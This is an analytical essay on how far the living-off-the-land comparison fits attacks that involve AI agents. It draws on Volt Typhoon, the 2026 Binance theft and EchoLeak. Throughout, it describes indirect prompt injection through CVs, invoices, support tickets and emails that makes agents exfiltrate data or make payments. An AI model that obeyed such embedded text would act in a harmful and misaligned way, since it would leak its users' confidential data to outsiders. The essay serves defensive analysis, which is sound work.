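# Where the living-off-the-land analogy breaks when an AI model is the operator

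## Why AI agent attacks are compared with living-off-the-land attacks

Living off the land means attacking a computer system with the legitimate tools already on it instead of malware (software written to do harm). Intruders have done this for years, and more recently security writers have begun to use the phrase, or a variation on it, for attacks that involve AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions using tools such as email, files or a command line. The two kinds of attack are compared because an agent under an outsider's influence also works through tools that its owner approved. It is less clear how much the comparison helps defenders, partly because people use it for several different kinds of event.

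### Ordinary tools in the wrong hands

Quick Assist is a Microsoft program that lets a help-desk technician see and control a colleague's computer remotely. For example, an employee whose printer has stopped working calls the help desk and grants the technician access. The technician opens a few folders, changes a setting and disconnects. If the technician is an impostor, very little looks different, because the program is the same and the employee grants access in the same way.

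CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes such a case. A criminal group that the security company calls Chatty Spider persuaded an employee of a US law firm to grant access through Quick Assist, and within about four minutes the group was trying to copy files out. A firewall blocked the first attempt, which used a common file-transfer program, so the group switched to Google Drive. CrowdStrike's staff noticed before the copying finished. The group had downloaded the file-transfer program during the intrusion, so a strict definition of living off the land might exclude it, but it was also an ordinary product with legitimate uses.

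Antivirus software traditionally looks for signatures, which are patterns that match known malicious programs. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch and Hutchins, 2025) points out that system tools leave no such signature and that organisations typically put them on the list of software allowed to run. Defenders therefore have to judge an action's purpose from its circumstances, such as who took it, when, and what came next. CrowdStrike describes this as finding "malicious intent within otherwise legitimate actions". The company reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020. That figure comes from one company's customers and includes more than living off the land, such as intruders logging in with stolen passwords. *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL*, issued in 2024 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, attributes living-off-the-land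 activity inside critical infrastructure to Chinese and Russian state-sponsored groups.

### How an agent works, and how text can redirect it

An agent runs in a loop. The model receives the developer's instructions and the user's request as one stream of text and produces a continuation. Sometimes that continuation is a tool call, a request to a connected program to, for example, read a file or send a message. Conventional software carries out the call and adds the result to the stream. The model then continues from the longer text, perhaps with another tool call, until it produces a final answer. If a user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, the agent makes one call to list the messages and more calls to open them, and the content of every message it opens joins the same stream as the user's request.

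Strangers wrote some of those messages. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why this is a problem. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and information. Developers can mark outside content as data, or train a model to prioritize the developer's instructions, but David C thinks such methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

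Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or developer did not give. It is indirect when the text is in content the model reads. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The model may follow that instruction even though the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system.

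The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor enters on a web page runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by building queries so that the database never treats the visitor's text as a command. David C thinks prompt injection may never get an equivalent remedy, and suggests that designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit the damage it can do.

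A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The idea is much older than language models. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a paper on confused deputy failures in agents, cites Norm Hardy's 1988 article on the subject.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to the inbox of invoices. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent reading the inbox passes the request to a second agent, which handles finance, but omits the restriction that the user authorised only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify which program is calling, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

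The paper identifies three ways this differs from the classic problem. Whether the model acts depends probabilistically on the text it is given. Authority passes along a chain of people, agents and services, and a limit on that authority can be lost along the way. The hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's output, whereas the classic problem involved an explicit request to the program.

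Some researchers use "confused deputy" more narrowly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the term when a logged-in user makes a request and the agent can reach things the user cannot. For example, an employee who has no right to open the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent, which does have access, answers. On that definition, an agent with only its user's permissions is never a confused deputy, even when it follows instructions in a stranger's email. The broader sense covers that case too, so it suits the comparison with living off the land better.

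### The comparison as its proponents make it

The most widely shared vocabulary for these attacks comes from two public catalogues. OWASP (2025), a community that publishes free guidance on software security, released one of them, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025 with help from more than 100 contributors. Its second entry, ASI02, is "tool misuse and exploitation". Microsoft, whose staff helped review the list, summarises the entry in *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* as the misuse of legitimate tools through unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool outputs.

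Chaining here means combining permitted actions into a result that nobody approved. *Living off the agent*, an account of ASI02 by the security vendor Aviatrix, gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a ticket, looks up the customer's record and emails it to an address an attacker put in the ticket. All three actions are part of the agent's job. Microsoft similarly warns that an agent can be "working as designed" while taking steps a person would be unlikely to approve.

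ASI02 does not match living off the land exactly. OWASP lists redirecting an agent's goals through injected text separately, as ASI01, so the support-ticket attack arguably belongs under both entries. ASI02 also covers tool misuse that results from an honest user's ambiguous instructions, whereas living off the land always involves an intruder.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains the other catalogue, ATLAS, which lists techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry *AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers attackers who use their access to an agent to reach its tools, including tools that ordinary users cannot reach directly. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers data that leaves through a tool call, for instance in an email or a changed customer record, "as part of a seemingly legitimate action". A third entry, *AI Agent*, is probably the closest to living off the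 land, because it covers attackers who turn an agent already on the victim's system into a channel for controlling that system from outside.

Most of the slogans have come from security companies. In SecurityWeek's *Living off the AI*, Etay Maor of Cato Networks presents AI as the next stage after living off the land and "living off the cloud", in which attackers hid their traffic among popular cloud services. Intellyx's *Living off the agent*, written for the security company Straiker, appeared in May 2026. Aviatrix defines "living off the agent" more fully, as an attack in which the adversary supplies no malicious program, the agent's existing tools provide the capability, and every action runs under an identity the organisation has approved. These companies sell protection for agents or networks, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger, but their description of the mechanism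 agrees with the OWASP and MITRE entries.

In ITPro's 2026 article *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’*, Zeki Turedi, CrowdStrike's field chief technology officer for Europe, compared agents with PowerShell, a command tool built into Windows that intruders have long abused. Turedi argued that PowerShell has limited reach, while an agent could in theory reach every part of an organisation's technology. Turedi added that organisations are giving agents the full privileges of the human user, and that it is hard to tell from identity records whether a person or an agent is acting.

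That claim depends heavily on the qualifier "in theory." An agent can reach the systems that someone has connected to it, and a senior administrator using PowerShell can reach a great deal too. The greater danger that Turedi describes seems to come from how much access companies give agents, which they could change.

The support-ticket example still resembles a living-off-the-land attack, because the tools are approved, the permissions are valid and a scanner has no malicious file to find. A defender who examined the agent's calls one at a time would probably pass all of them. Legitimate agents also make detection harder. CrowdStrike (2026) found in its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* that agents' activity adds to the signals its threat hunters have to assess, and makes malicious behaviour harder to separate from expected behaviour.

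The comparison leaves out how actions are chosen. PowerShell runs the command an intruder gives it, while an AI agent receives a request in ordinary language and its model selects the tool calls.

### Four situations under one name

Writers who make the comparison tend to conflate four situations, which differ in who instructs the agent, whose agent it is, and what evidence a defender could find.

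Most discussions of "living off the agent" seem to be about an outsider who steers the victim's agent through text. Examples include the doctored CV, the payment request among the invoices, and EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant made public in 2025, where the text arrived by email. The outsider needs no account and no software on the victim's system. This looks much like living off the land because it involves approved tools, valid permissions and no malware, but living off the land is normally something an intruder does after getting in. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) defines it as a practice for a device the intruder has already accessed, whereas someone who hides a line in a CV has not accessed anything beforehand.

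An intruder with stolen access may instead use the victim's agent directly, typing requests to it as an employee would. The intruder doesn't need to inject text, because the instructions arrive through the proper channel from what appears to be the legitimate user. MITRE's entry on tool invocation fits this case well, since it assumes the attacker already has access to the agent. Of the four cases, this is the closest to the traditional technique, with the agent in place of PowerShell. If the agent can reach more than the stolen account can, the intruder also gains that extra access, as the employee did in the salary example, and the narrow definition of a confused deputy applies.

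Malware can also use an AI assistant on the victim's machine. In August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a package that programmers use to build software. According to CrowdStrike, code in those packages used the victims' AI assistants, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing login credentials and cryptocurrency. Defenders can look for this malware, so a central part of the comparison with living-off-the-land attacks fails here.

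Oesch and Hutchins used "living off the LLM" to describe a related possibility, that an intruder could use language models already on the victim's device. *Living off the Local Model* extends the idea to the small models that browsers such as Chrome now download. Most malware that relies on a language model has had to contact one over the internet, using credentials that the provider can cancel and producing traffic that a defender can watch. Malware that uses a model on the device can avoid both the credentials and the traffic.

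Reports of the Nx attack also show how easily these situations are confused. In the press release for its *Global Threat Report*, CrowdStrike (2026) states that adversaries exploited AI tools at more than 90 organisations by injecting malicious prompts. In the full report, that figure refers to customers whose systems were running the malicious Nx code. It doesn't establish that an assistant carried out the attacker's request at each of them, and a reader of the press release could easily picture 90 cases of outsiders steering agents through documents or emails. ITPro then cited attacks on AI tools at "dozens of organizations", from the same report, as evidence that the risk Turedi described had become a reality. But Turedi's warning was about agents with broad access to a company's systems, not malicious code calling an assistant on a programmer's computer.

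Finally, an attacker can run their own agent. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* found evidence that some attackers had carried out operations through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with minimal human oversight, though not yet at scale. In September, Nicole (2026) reported in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* that CrowdStrike had tracked 26 "agentic adversaries" in 30 days. This suggests that the practice had since spread, although the count doesn't measure how much work each adversary left to an agent.

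The agent in such an operation works for the person who started it, so nobody has to hijack it. It has whatever access to the victim's systems the attacker has stolen or gained by breaking in. It may well live off the land in the original sense, by using PowerShell or a remote-access program already on the victim's computers. The defender then faces the familiar problem of an intruder using legitimate tools, except that a model is choosing the commands.

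## Volt Typhoon and what defenders assume about a human intruder

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government and several of its allies attribute to the Chinese state. It is probably the best-known user of living-off-the-land techniques, and official advice on defending against them is based partly on its intrusions. That advice was written with human intruders in mind, so it is a useful source for what defenders assume about them.

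### Years inside American infrastructure

In May 2023 Microsoft (2023) reported that Volt Typhoon had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted organisations in Guam and elsewhere in the United States, in sectors including communications, utilities and education. Microsoft had moderate confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia during a future crisis.

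In February 2024, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* gave a fuller account. CISA issued the advisory jointly with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in four allied countries. The agencies had confirmed break-ins at multiple infrastructure organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater. Some victims were small organisations with limited security that provided critical services to larger ones. The agencies also found indications that the group had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years, which would put it there by early 2019, about two years before the starting date Microsoft had given.

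The group typically began by studying the target, including its network layout, its security measures, its key technical staff and the usual behaviour of its users. It then exploited a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a router, a firewall or the VPN server that employees use to connect from outside. Sometimes the flaw was already public and the owner hadn't installed the fix. In other cases it was a zero-day, meaning that no fix existed yet.

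Once in, the group looked for an administrator's login credentials, which some victims had stored insecurely on the device. These let it move between computers through remote-access services, much as the organisation's own administrators do. Its usual goal was the domain controller, the server that checks passwords on a Windows network. The group could copy the account database from that server and try to crack the passwords on its own computers.

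The group did most of this work with tools that come with Windows, which let it list accounts, find other machines, read event logs and copy files. Microsoft observed that people were typing the commands by hand, and that some commands looked experimental because the operators adjusted and repeated them. On rare occasions the group used malware and outside tools, including a well-known program for stealing passwords. It also deleted selected logs to hide its activity.

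CISA and its partners report that Volt Typhoon connected to one water and wastewater utility through its VPN with an administrator's credentials and spent nine months moving between servers. One of those servers, next to the systems that control physical equipment, held saved connection details that may have given the group access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The agencies don't claim that the group tampered with the equipment.

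After getting working accounts, Volt Typhoon did little else in most networks. It returned to the same victims over several years, apparently to check that its stolen passwords still worked. At one organisation it probably copied the account database from three domain controllers over four years. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis or conflict, and that its behaviour didn't fit ordinary espionage.

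More recent evidence complicates that conclusion. *Silent Train* (Black Lotus Labs, 2026) describes how the group has reached its targets since late 2023 through chains of hacked routers and other devices. The lab, part of the telecommunications company Lumen, notified hundreds of victims over three years. Its lead researcher, Mike Horka, told Zetter (2026), in an article also called *Silent Train*, that the group had taken documents about military operations as well as credentials, and that it was probably both spying and preparing for conflict.

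Zetter also reported that the intruders often stay in a network for only hours or minutes and then erase their traces. This is consistent with the five-year figure, which describes how long the group could get in. Someone with working passwords can leave and come back, so the group need not have been active in the network for all of that time.

### How the joint guidance tries to catch such an intruder

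On the same day as the advisory, CISA (2024) and its partners published joint guidance on living off the land. They based it on the earlier Volt Typhoon findings, other incidents they had investigated, and red-team exercises, in which security staff attack a network with permission to test its defenses. CISA's red teams often used living-off-the-land techniques in these exercises, and the defenders rarely detected them.

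The agencies found several reasons for this. Many organisations had no record of what normal activity on their network looked like. They let every user run powerful administrative tools, whether or not they needed them. Security staff often worked separately from the IT staff who could have told them whether an action was routine. Detection products sometimes ignored built-in tools, either because the vendor assumed they were safe or because administrators had asked for exemptions. Default settings left important details out of the logs, while scanners and other automated systems filled those logs with harmless actions that looked suspicious.

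To see how the agencies' main recommendations would help, suppose an intruder steals a water company administrator's password, signs in from another country at two in the morning, and uses only approved tools.

Detailed logging gives the company a record of the commands. The agencies advise sending logs to a central store where nobody can alter them, so that an intruder who deletes the copy on one machine doesn't destroy the evidence. Deleting a log can also reveal the intruder. CISA's earlier advisory, *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*, told defenders to investigate every cleared log, because organisations don't generally clear them.

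The log is more useful if the company also has a baseline, a record of normal activity to compare it with. For administrators' accounts, CISA and its partners recommend recording which tools each person uses, which commands they run, when they work and which machines they connect to. They also suggest recording the order in which programs usually start. If the real administrator works during the day and never connects to the billing server, a night-time session on that server stands out.

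Behaviour analytics software makes such comparisons automatically and combines evidence from several sources. The agencies say that a single sign rarely reveals living off the land. Administrators sometimes work at night, so a late login means little by itself, but one from a new location followed by a copy of the account database is much harder to explain. The software can also detect when one account signs in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

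Allowlisting means specifying which programs may run, and ideally for which employees. It wouldn't stop the intruder from using a tool that the administrator needs. But it could block any extra tools the intruder brought in, and an intruder who had stolen a billing clerk's password instead couldn't run administrative tools. The agencies add that allowlisting makes activity easier to monitor by pushing it into a narrower path.

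Requiring a physical security key as well as a password might have kept the intruder out, because the stolen password alone wouldn't have been enough. The agencies also recommend granting administrative rights only for a particular task and a limited time, so that an intruder who took over the account wouldn't have those rights for most of the day.

Least privilege means giving each account and program only the access its job requires. Together with dividing the network into separate parts, it limits how far an intruder can get. It can also help with detection, because an intruder who explores will probably try to reach systems the account isn't allowed to use, and the firewall records the blocked attempts.

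The agencies don't call any of these measures foolproof. Their advice comes from investigations and exercises, which reveal what went wrong but don't measure how many intrusions each recommendation would prevent. The measures also depend on each other. Logs are of limited use to a company that doesn't know what normal activity looks like, and that baseline is hard to build if every user can run any program.

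### Five assumptions behind the advice

The agencies don't list what they take for granted about an intruder, but their advice seems to depend on five assumptions:

1. Access: an intruder must first obtain an account, a device or an exploit (a means of taking advantage of a software flaw).
2. Intent: the actions in a session show whether the account's owner is at work.
3. Repeatability: the same command does the same thing each time.
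4. Pace: people have time to notice and respond between an intruder's steps.
5. Neutral tools: a tool has no judgement of its own, and a person outside it is responsible for what it does.

The agencies come close to stating the first two assumptions. The other three are mostly inferences from their recommendations. All five had weaknesses before anyone connected a language model to a company's email, so AI is not to blame every time one of them fails.

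CISA and its partners describe intruders who gain an "initial foothold" through internet-facing systems and then use built-in tools, so they recommend extra scrutiny of those systems. Some people can do harm without gaining such a foothold, and the idea that everyone needs one is an inference from the guidance. A disgruntled employee already has an account, and the agencies recommend behaviour analytics partly to detect insiders. A fraudster who emails a false invoice to the accounts department may not need an account at all, because an employee makes the payment. Companies tend to treat this as fraud rather than network intrusion, but it is probably the closest older equivalent of an attacker using text to redirect an AI agent.

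The agencies come close to stating the assumption about intent. They write that logs of one remote administration tool's commands provide "crucial information about the nature and intent of the process". They also observe that an ordinary office worker typically never opens a command prompt, but someone who has taken over that worker's account might.

This works less well for administrators, who open command prompts all the time. In the 2023 advisory, CISA and its partners warned that many of the signs they listed also appear in legitimate administration, and that defenders shouldn't assume they are malicious without further investigation. The agencies think Volt Typhoon may sometimes have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours to keep from setting off alerts. It also routed much of its traffic through hacked devices in the victim's area. The intruder at the water company was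 therefore an easy case. A more careful one would sign in at ten in the morning from a local address and do what the administrator usually does. An insider is harder still to detect, because the attacker is the account's real owner and is at work.

The agencies say less about repeatability. They come closest when they advise that the use of automated tools should be "predictably bounded" by the time of day, the machines involved and the accounts affected. They also suggest alerts when someone runs a built-in tool in an unusual way. Such alerts make sense only if a command that was harmless yesterday will be harmless today under the same conditions. Investigators rely on the same assumption when they read an old command in a log and work out what it did.

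Human intruders were never repeatable in this sense, although their tools mostly were. Volt Typhoon's operators changed their commands by trial and error. An intruder can also write the same command in several ways, for instance by shortening words, so a rule that looks for the exact wording will miss some versions. The agencies told defenders to allow for this variation. Although many commands could produce the same effect, defenders could still assume that a given command would have the same effect each time it ran on the same system in the same state.

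Keeping logs for longer and searching them for signs of a prolonged intrusion also implicitly assumes that the intruder moves slowly enough for staff to act before the serious damage is done. The agencies recommend automating log review, which should make unusual activity easier to notice, but people still have to investigate what the software finds. The agencies report that an investigation in a large organisation may take several months, during which the intruders extend their access.

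Volt Typhoon stayed inside some of its victims' networks for years without their noticing. A patient intruder does very little on any given day, and the few suspicious events are easy to miss among the routine ones. Other human intruders, such as Chatty Spider at the law firm, move within minutes, too fast for a months-long investigation to help. Volt Typhoon now seems to make short visits too. Horka told Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, that its sessions averaged roughly four hours and that it could assemble a new chain of hacked devices in under two minutes. The two-minute figure covers only preparing the route to a victim, so we can't infer from it how quickly the group moved once inside.

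Defenders may have had least reason to question the assumption that tools are neutral. CISA and its partners warn against trusting a program just because it is legitimate, and in the longer term they recommend "zero trust", in which neither programs nor the accounts that use them are automatically trusted. But their concern is who is running the program and why. The file is identical whether an administrator or an intruder runs it, and it doesn't evaluate the request in either case.

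Responsibility was already more complicated than this assumption implies. The agencies argue that software manufacturers share it when they ship products with weak default settings or charge extra for the logs that would reveal an attack. A company that lets every employee run administrative tools presumably bears some of it too. Automated software complicates it further, since a vulnerability scanner may take powerful actions when nobody is at the keyboard. But the scanner follows fixed instructions, so an investigator can usually look up who configured it and what they told it to do.

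## The Binance theft of 2026, where intruders used the company's own AI tool

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. It may be the largest financial theft ever. At one step, the intruders used Binance's own AI tool, but the rest of the intrusion resembled the attacks described in official advice on living off the land. The case is therefore useful for judging how much an AI tool changes an otherwise conventional attack, although Binance has disclosed very little about the tool.

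The company published its initial findings on 3 November. Greig (2026) reported in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that the FBI had blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored group, and that North Korea denied involvement.

### From a search advert to the wallets

In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets (its stores of cryptocurrency) wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. The engineer clicked a malicious advert in a search engine and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the hackers had learned what the engineer's job was and who else was on the team.

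Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed the theft on "vibe coding", or programming by telling an AI model what to write. That seems too strong, because although the engineer was looking for an AI tool, the malware came with the installer, and Binance replaced that computer long before the money disappeared.

The hackers' next approach worked better. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how someone posing as a project director contacted another Binance engineer in September through a genuine recruitment site. The first interviewer, supposedly from human resources, shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to build trust. Near the end of a second interview, the hackers told the engineer to download an "assignment" onto a work computer. Setting up the assignment ran hidden code that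 Binance's security software did not detect. The code replaced part of a legitimate programming tool and connected the computer to a server the hackers controlled.

On 20 October, the hackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more. One belonged to the wallet engineer from June, whose computer Binance had already replaced once, and the other to a second wallet engineer. On the first engineer's computer, the hackers found a stored credential for deploying containers, the packaged environments in which companies run applications.

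Between 17:15 and 19:56 on 29 October, the hackers logged in to the second wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen credential to deploy a container, and ran a malicious script. This gave them access to the internal service that signs, or authorises, Binance's transfers. From 20:05 UTC they took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five internet-connected wallets in four minutes. According to Greig, the first transactions were worth almost $400 million. Binance received an alert about large transfers and began to investigate, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin then left the exchange.

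Suspending withdrawals didn't stop the theft. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) explains that the hackers had used a feature of the Ethereum blockchain that lets an account delegate some of its rights to a program. These authorisations let them move money without going through Binance's normal withdrawal system. Binance had no procedure for cancelling the authorisations and had to develop one during the attack. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

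### An old kind of intrusion with one new tool

The Binance theft looks like the case where an intruder with stolen access uses the victim's AI directly, which is the closest of the four situations to traditional living off the land. The hackers got inside by deceiving employees, then used a legitimate internal tool from a computer that Binance had issued to one of its engineers. Volt Typhoon used remote-access services in much the same way after obtaining an administrator's credentials.

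The match isn't perfect, because these hackers relied on malware more than Volt Typhoon did. Parts of the final stage may fit the comparison better than the AI step does. Apart from the script, the hackers used a genuine credential and Binance's own software deployment system and signing service, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that this stage involved AI.

Much of the older advice therefore applies, including limiting how long powerful rights last. A deployment credential that expired after a few hours would probably have been useless by 29 October, although hackers who still controlled the wallet engineer's computer could perhaps have waited for the next one. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that companies need controls on what employees can download and run on a work laptop, but conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without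 getting in the way of their work.

Binance listed the techniques as fake interviews, malicious downloads, "compromised internal AI tooling", the takeover of employees' computers and the method of authorising transfers. It didn't mention prompt injection. The phrase about AI tooling could conceivably include it, but the hackers took over an engineer's computer before they used the tool, so injection can't have been how they first got in.

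Binance also reported that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. Greig lists the methods as fake job offers, malware disguised as developer tools, compromised browser extensions, malicious video-conferencing software and other forms of social engineering. These are only the attempts that one company caught from one suspected adversary, so they can't show how common prompt injection is elsewhere. They do suggest that some well-resourced attackers still find it worthwhile to spend months deceiving employees and stealing credentials, even though prompt injection gives them another way in.

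### What the AI tool contributed

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, said the new element in the theft was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. Segal said none of the other steps required a model. They involved a poisoned package manager (Homebrew), a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad.

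This reading fits the public accounts, but it covers only what the attack required. The hackers may still have used their own AI. Landymore speculated that they used it to generate the interviewer's photos and videos, but acknowledged that Binance's report left this unclear.

Segal also called the theft the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as large, because the malicious Nx packages had used the AI assistants on victims' computers a year earlier.

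Some of Segal's advice has nothing to do with AI. Engineers can keep unfamiliar code off their work laptops by running it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. Segal also pointed out that an employee who becomes suspicious after a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting to a job search. Companies could promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report. Segal had no information on whether this happened at Binance.

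Binance hasn't publicly identified the AI tool or explained what the hackers asked it to do. We don't know whether it was an agent that could act on other computers or an assistant that only produced text. We also don't know whether it had the permissions of the engineer whose computer the hackers had taken over, or wider ones. Most importantly for the comparison, Binance hasn't disclosed whether a model made any choice that affected the outcome.

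Reporters describe this step differently. Muncaster writes that the attacker "accessed" the tool, AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) says the attacker used it alongside the compromised computer, and Landymore calls it "hijacked". The wording matters because hijacking a tool may involve altering its software, while using it may only involve typing a request. Binance's phrase, "compromised internal AI tooling", could describe either.

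At least one summary overstates the tool's role. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) opens by saying that the hackers used the tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets". But according to the same article, the tool helped them reach two engineers' computers, and they used stolen credentials to reach the wallets nine days later.

After the theft, Binance rebuilt the tool, its access controls and the affected wallet system, and replaced the compromised computers. Rebuilding the tool isn't good evidence that it had too much access, because a company would probably rebuild anything intruders had touched, whatever had gone wrong.

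The account of the theft so far comes mostly from Binance, but an outside review could answer some of these questions. Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, promised one in a CNBC interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reported on 24 November that Binance had engaged three security companies, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains. None of them appears to have published findings by early December. Bulusu describes their task as reviewing Binance's security procedures, so their work may not explain what the AI tool did, and Binance may not publish all of it.

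### Testing the five assumptions

The assumption about access holds, because the hackers needed a computer inside Binance before they could use the AI tool, and it took them from June to September to get one they could keep. Binance's response in June also partly worked. Nobody has reported that the hackers kept control of the wallet engineer's original computer, although they kept what they had learned about the team.

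Defenders also assume that they can tell from the actions in a session whether the account's owner is at work. Here they either couldn't tell or could tell only too late. The published accounts mention no alert between the fake interview and the theft, and the alert that started Binance's response was about the stolen money leaving. Stolen credentials have always caused this problem. A comparison with normal activity might have flagged the use of one engineer's credential from another engineer's computer, but that may have been routine on the team, and Binance hasn't described what its monitoring recorded. Binance has since expanded its AI-based detection of unusual behaviour.

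It is unclear whether the AI tool made intent harder to judge. Its activity may have looked like the engineer's normal work, or it may have been obviously strange to anyone who checked. Finding out would require the tool's logs and some record of how Binance's engineers usually used it.

It is also unknown whether the AI tool would respond the same way to the same request again. The malicious script and the signing service were presumably conventional software, so an investigator could work out what they did and expect them to do the same again. For the AI tool, an investigator would need the hackers' request and the tool's response, and would then have to test whether repeating the request gave the same result. The request, the response and the results of any such test are not public.

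The evidence on pace is mixed. Binance had more than a month between the fake interview and the theft, nine days after the hackers used the AI tool, and at least a few minutes between the deployment of the container and the first transfer. People could have responded in the first two periods if something had alerted them. Once the transfers began, the hackers took the XRP in only four minutes, and Binance spent most of the next four hours trying to stop the rest. But cryptocurrency transfers are fast whoever orders them, and a script can send many without a model's help. The AI tool may have saved the hackers time on 20 October, but the published accounts give only the date they used it, so its effect on their speed is unknown.

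The last assumption is that tools are neutral. This holds for the container system and the signing service, which carried out instructions without evaluating their purpose. It is unclear whether it holds for the AI tool. If the tool only passed on the hackers' commands, it was as neutral as PowerShell. If a model worked out how to reach the two engineers' computers, or could have refused to help, it had some influence over what happened. In either case, the hackers had chosen their target months before they used the tool.

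## EchoLeak, where an email did the work of a stolen password

The hackers who robbed Binance spent months deceiving its engineers before they could use the company's AI tool. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, would have let an outsider influence a company's AI assistant just by sending an email. Microsoft fixed it before the public disclosure in June 2025, and nobody has reported a real attack that used it. Even so, it seriously challenges the assumption that an attacker must first get inside.

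### How an email could reach confidential files

Copilot is built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the emails, files and chats the employee is allowed to see, adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads, and writes an answer. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) points out that only people inside an organisation can use Copilot, but it also searches messages from outside.

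Suppose an attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee ignores it. Later, the employee asks Copilot about a project, and its search retrieves the email along with some confidential documents. Both are now part of the model's input, and the model may follow the attacker's instructions. In EchoLeak, those instructions made Copilot write an answer that sent confidential details to a server the attacker controlled.

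Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to click a link or open an attachment. The employee does have to ask Copilot something that brings up the email, though. *Trust No AI* (2024), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an earlier attack on the same product, from February 2024, that also began with an email but worked only if the employee clicked a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

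EchoLeak could expose anything in the text Copilot was working from, including earlier conversations and any documents it had retrieved. It couldn't expose files that the employee didn't have permission to open. If the employee was a senior manager, though, an attacker might still be able to reach most of the company's secrets.

Aim Security, an AI security startup, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Its cofounder Adir Gruss said the team had spent about three months working out how Copilot operated (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found more problems in May, and took five months in all to fix the flaw. Gruss thought that was very slow, and said it was partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about a new kind of flaw.

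Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw hadn't affected any customers, and Ravia writes that Aim knew of none either. More than a year later, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reported no known exploitation. These statements depend heavily on Microsoft's records, which outsiders can't easily check.

EchoLeak has no known victim, though some descriptions make it sound more like an attack than it was. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a working product, but their timeline describes a private discovery and a repair before publication. The researchers demonstrated the theft on a real product, which is strong evidence that an attacker could have done the same.

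### Nothing for a login check to refuse

Neither a physical security key nor an alert for logins from unusual places would have stopped EchoLeak, because the only person who logged in was the employee. Copilot searched only files that the employee was allowed to read. The attacker had to send an email, which most companies let almost anyone do, and the email contained no malware for a scanner to find. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, but both recorded that an attacker needed no privileges.

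Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more powerful program to reach protected data. This is the confused deputy problem in its broader sense.

Unlike a false invoice, EchoLeak didn't depend on deceiving an employee, so training staff to recognise suspicious messages would have done little good.

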